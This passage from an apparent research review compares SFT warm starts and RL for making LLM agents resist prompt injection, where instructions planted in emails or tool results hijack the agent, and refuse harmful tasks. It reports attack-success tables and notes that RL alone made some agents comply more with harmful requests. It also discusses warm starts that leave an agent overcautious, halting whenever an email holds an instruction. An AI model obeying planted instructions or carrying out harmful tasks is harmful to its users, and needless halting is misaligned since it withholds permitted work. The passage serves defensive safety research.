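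| Training | Qwen3-4B, ToolHazard-Bench | Qwen3-4B, AgentDojo | Qwen3-8B, ToolHazard-Bench | Qwen3-8B, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% / 25.1% | 30.0% / 14.2% | 67.6% / 36.1% | 43.1% / 29.2% |
| Clean SFT | 67.3% / 29.9% | 37.9% / 14.7% | 74.2% / 22.5% | 45.8% / 27.8% |
| Clean SFT, clean RL | 68.9% / 32.4% | 40.1% / 13.1% | 73.9% / 19.3% | 46.5% / 27.1% |
| Clean SFT, attacked RL | 70.7% / 22.8% | 41.7% / 7.2% | 75.9% / 18.1% | 52.1% / 18.3% |

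Demonstrations without attacks made the smaller agent much more capable but somewhat easier to hijack, probably because it also became better at carrying out the attacker's task. On AgentDojo, neither model became much more resistant to hijacking until RL included attacks. The contrast with FATE suggests that the content of the demonstrations determines what the warm start teaches. The attack-free demonstrations mainly taught competence, and most of the safety had to come from RL.

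The gains were smaller on new attacks. Mou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three ways of wording a planted instruction and tested it on three others. Attack success fell from 37.2% to 26.9%, but clean SFT and clean RL alone brought it down to 28.8%, so training on the other attacks contributed less than 2 percentage points.

### A comparison that includes RL alone

*SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests GRPO without a warm start. Its full method also gives the agent written guidance: a safety prompt and a bank of short procedures called skills. A stronger model revises this guidance based on the agent's failures. The agent then trains with SFT on its successful runs, with the guidance in context, and then with GRPO. The guidance stays in context at deployment, so the agent does not face the mismatch that FATE's repair prompt creates.

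Each cell gives the result for Qwen3.5-4B and then Qwen3-4B-Instruct. A lower harm score is better.

| Version | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo attacks succeed | AgentHarm harm score | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 59.8% / 44.3% | 2.4% / 13.4% | 56.5 / 35.0 | 29.0% / 7.4% |
| SFT alone | 60.8% / 53.6% | 1.5% / 7.1% | 51.6 / 18.3 | 36.9% / 10.8% |
| GRPO alone | 30.9% / 41.2% | 1.8% / 9.8% | 63.8 / 57.1 | 25.1% / 2.3% |
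| Evolved skills, no training | 65.0% / 49.5% | 0.9% / 2.0% | 16.8 / 15.2 | 77.0% / 22.9% |
| Full method | 61.9% / 60.8% | 0.8% / 2.4% | 12.3 / 15.5 | 83.8% / 71.9% |

GRPO alone made both agents comply more with harmful requests, and it halved the number of tasks that Qwen3.5-4B completed on AgentDojo. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the harm score rose by 22 points and the score on matching harmless tasks by 20. RL seems to have made that agent better at carrying out both kinds of task without teaching it to tell them apart.

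Rare refusals may be part of the reason. But an agent that refuses 7.4% of the time would refuse at least once in 46% of groups of eight rollouts, so GRPO should have had some refusals to reinforce.

The full method did far better, but the warm start may not explain the improvement, because the written guidance changed too. For Qwen3.5-4B, the skills alone, without any training, gave most of the safety improvement. Training added more for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, raising refusals of harmful tasks from 22.9% to 71.9%. A fair test of the warm start would use two copies of the agent with the same guidance and the same RL, but put only one through the SFT stage. None of these five safety studies reports that comparison.

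### Alternating demonstrations with RL

RL can also break an agent's ability to use tools. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on 300 tasks that each require several tool calls. The table shows accuracy on held-out tasks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 12.5% |
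| SFT | 16.8% | 20.0% |
| GRPO | 0% | 1.5% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 17.3% | 0% |
| Correct runs mixed into GRPO's groups | 1.5% | 0% |
| GRPO alternating with SFT on failed tasks | 20.0% | 23.3% |
| The same, with written reflections added | 25.8% | 19.5% |

During GRPO, the smaller model became increasingly likely to write the markers that open a tool call and end a turn. Eventually it opened a call and ended the turn without naming a tool.

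Running SFT before RL prevented the collapse in one model but only delayed it in the other. Alternating SFT and RL worked in both. Whenever all of the model's attempts at a task fail, Hao and colleagues add the correct solution to the next round of SFT, and they increase the share of RL over time. As in DAgger, the model's current failures determine which demonstrations it sees. But the solutions start at the beginning of the task rather than from the model's mistakes, so the model still gets no practice at recovering from them. The experiments measure competence in very small models, and larger agents may be more stable.

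### Safety training followed by helpfulness training

A safe start is of little use if later training erases it. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) tested whether it does, using ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. Most requests are legitimate but risky. In one, the user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without saying how much. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record. After safety training, it asked the user for the amount.

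Plaut trained four models with DPO, using pairs of better and worse runs collected from 27 models. One copy of each trained on safety and then on helpfulness, and others trained on only one of the two. The share of the safety gain that survived is

$$\frac{\text{Safety}(\text{safety, then helpfulness}) - \text{Safety}(\text{helpfulness only})}{\text{Safety}(\text{safety only}) - \text{Safety}(\text{helpfulness only})}.$$

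A value of 1 means the second stage kept all of the gain, and 0 means it erased the gain. The average was 0.84, with individual results from 0.64 to 1.05. In the reverse order, safety training erased almost all of the helpfulness gain.

A penalty keeps the second stage close to the safety-trained model, but the first stage had the same kind of penalty and still changed behavior a lot. Plaut could not rule out that the helpfulness training was weak. Unlike RL, DPO on stored runs also doesn't let an agent discover new unsafe shortcuts. Anthropic's test with harmlessness RL and Kang and colleagues' short run of task-only RL agree with Plaut's result. But earlier studies that Plaut cites found that helpfulness training made search agents comply with more harmful requests.

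Across all the training orders, models that became safer also became less helpful, and a straight line explained 77% of the variation. Training on both goals at once produced a result on the same line, even though some runs in the data were both safe and helpful, but that version had far fewer training pairs.

### What a warm start can cost

If the effects of early training persist, its faults may persist too. Suppose the demonstrations teach the mailbox agent to stop and ask the user whenever an email contains an instruction, and it now does so in 99% of attempts. It would be better to ignore the planted line and finish the summary, but that would appear in only about 8% of groups of eight attempts. The warm start would have recreated the problem it was meant to solve, with excessive caution in place of unsafe behavior. A KL penalty that keeps the agent close to its warm-started version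 would make this caution even harder to train away.

Hao and colleagues found a clear case of such narrowing. When a test required a different format for tool calls, the smaller model's score fell from 26.0% before training to 0% after SFT, and subsequent GRPO did not restore it. The model trained with GRPO alone scored 24.8% on this test, although it had collapsed in its usual format. GRPO's failure to restore the score after SFT agrees with Chu and colleagues' finding that RL could not recover a checkpoint that SFT had overfitted to one rule.

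There is less evidence that safety agents inherit bad habits from a teacher. FATE and SafeEvolve avoid this risk by training on the agent's own runs, and in FATE, using a stronger model to write the repairs worked nearly as well. The risk is probably greater when demonstrations contain long reasoning, which in Ren and colleagues' experiments taught models to argue themselves out of refusing.

A developer can limit these drawbacks by using demonstrations only for tasks where the agent produces no good attempts for RL to reinforce. Before training, the agent could attempt each sandboxed task eight times. If some attempts are both safe and useful, RL can reinforce those. If every attempt leaks the invoice or refuses the whole task, the agent needs a demonstration. A few more attempts after SFT would show whether its behavior now varies enough for RL.
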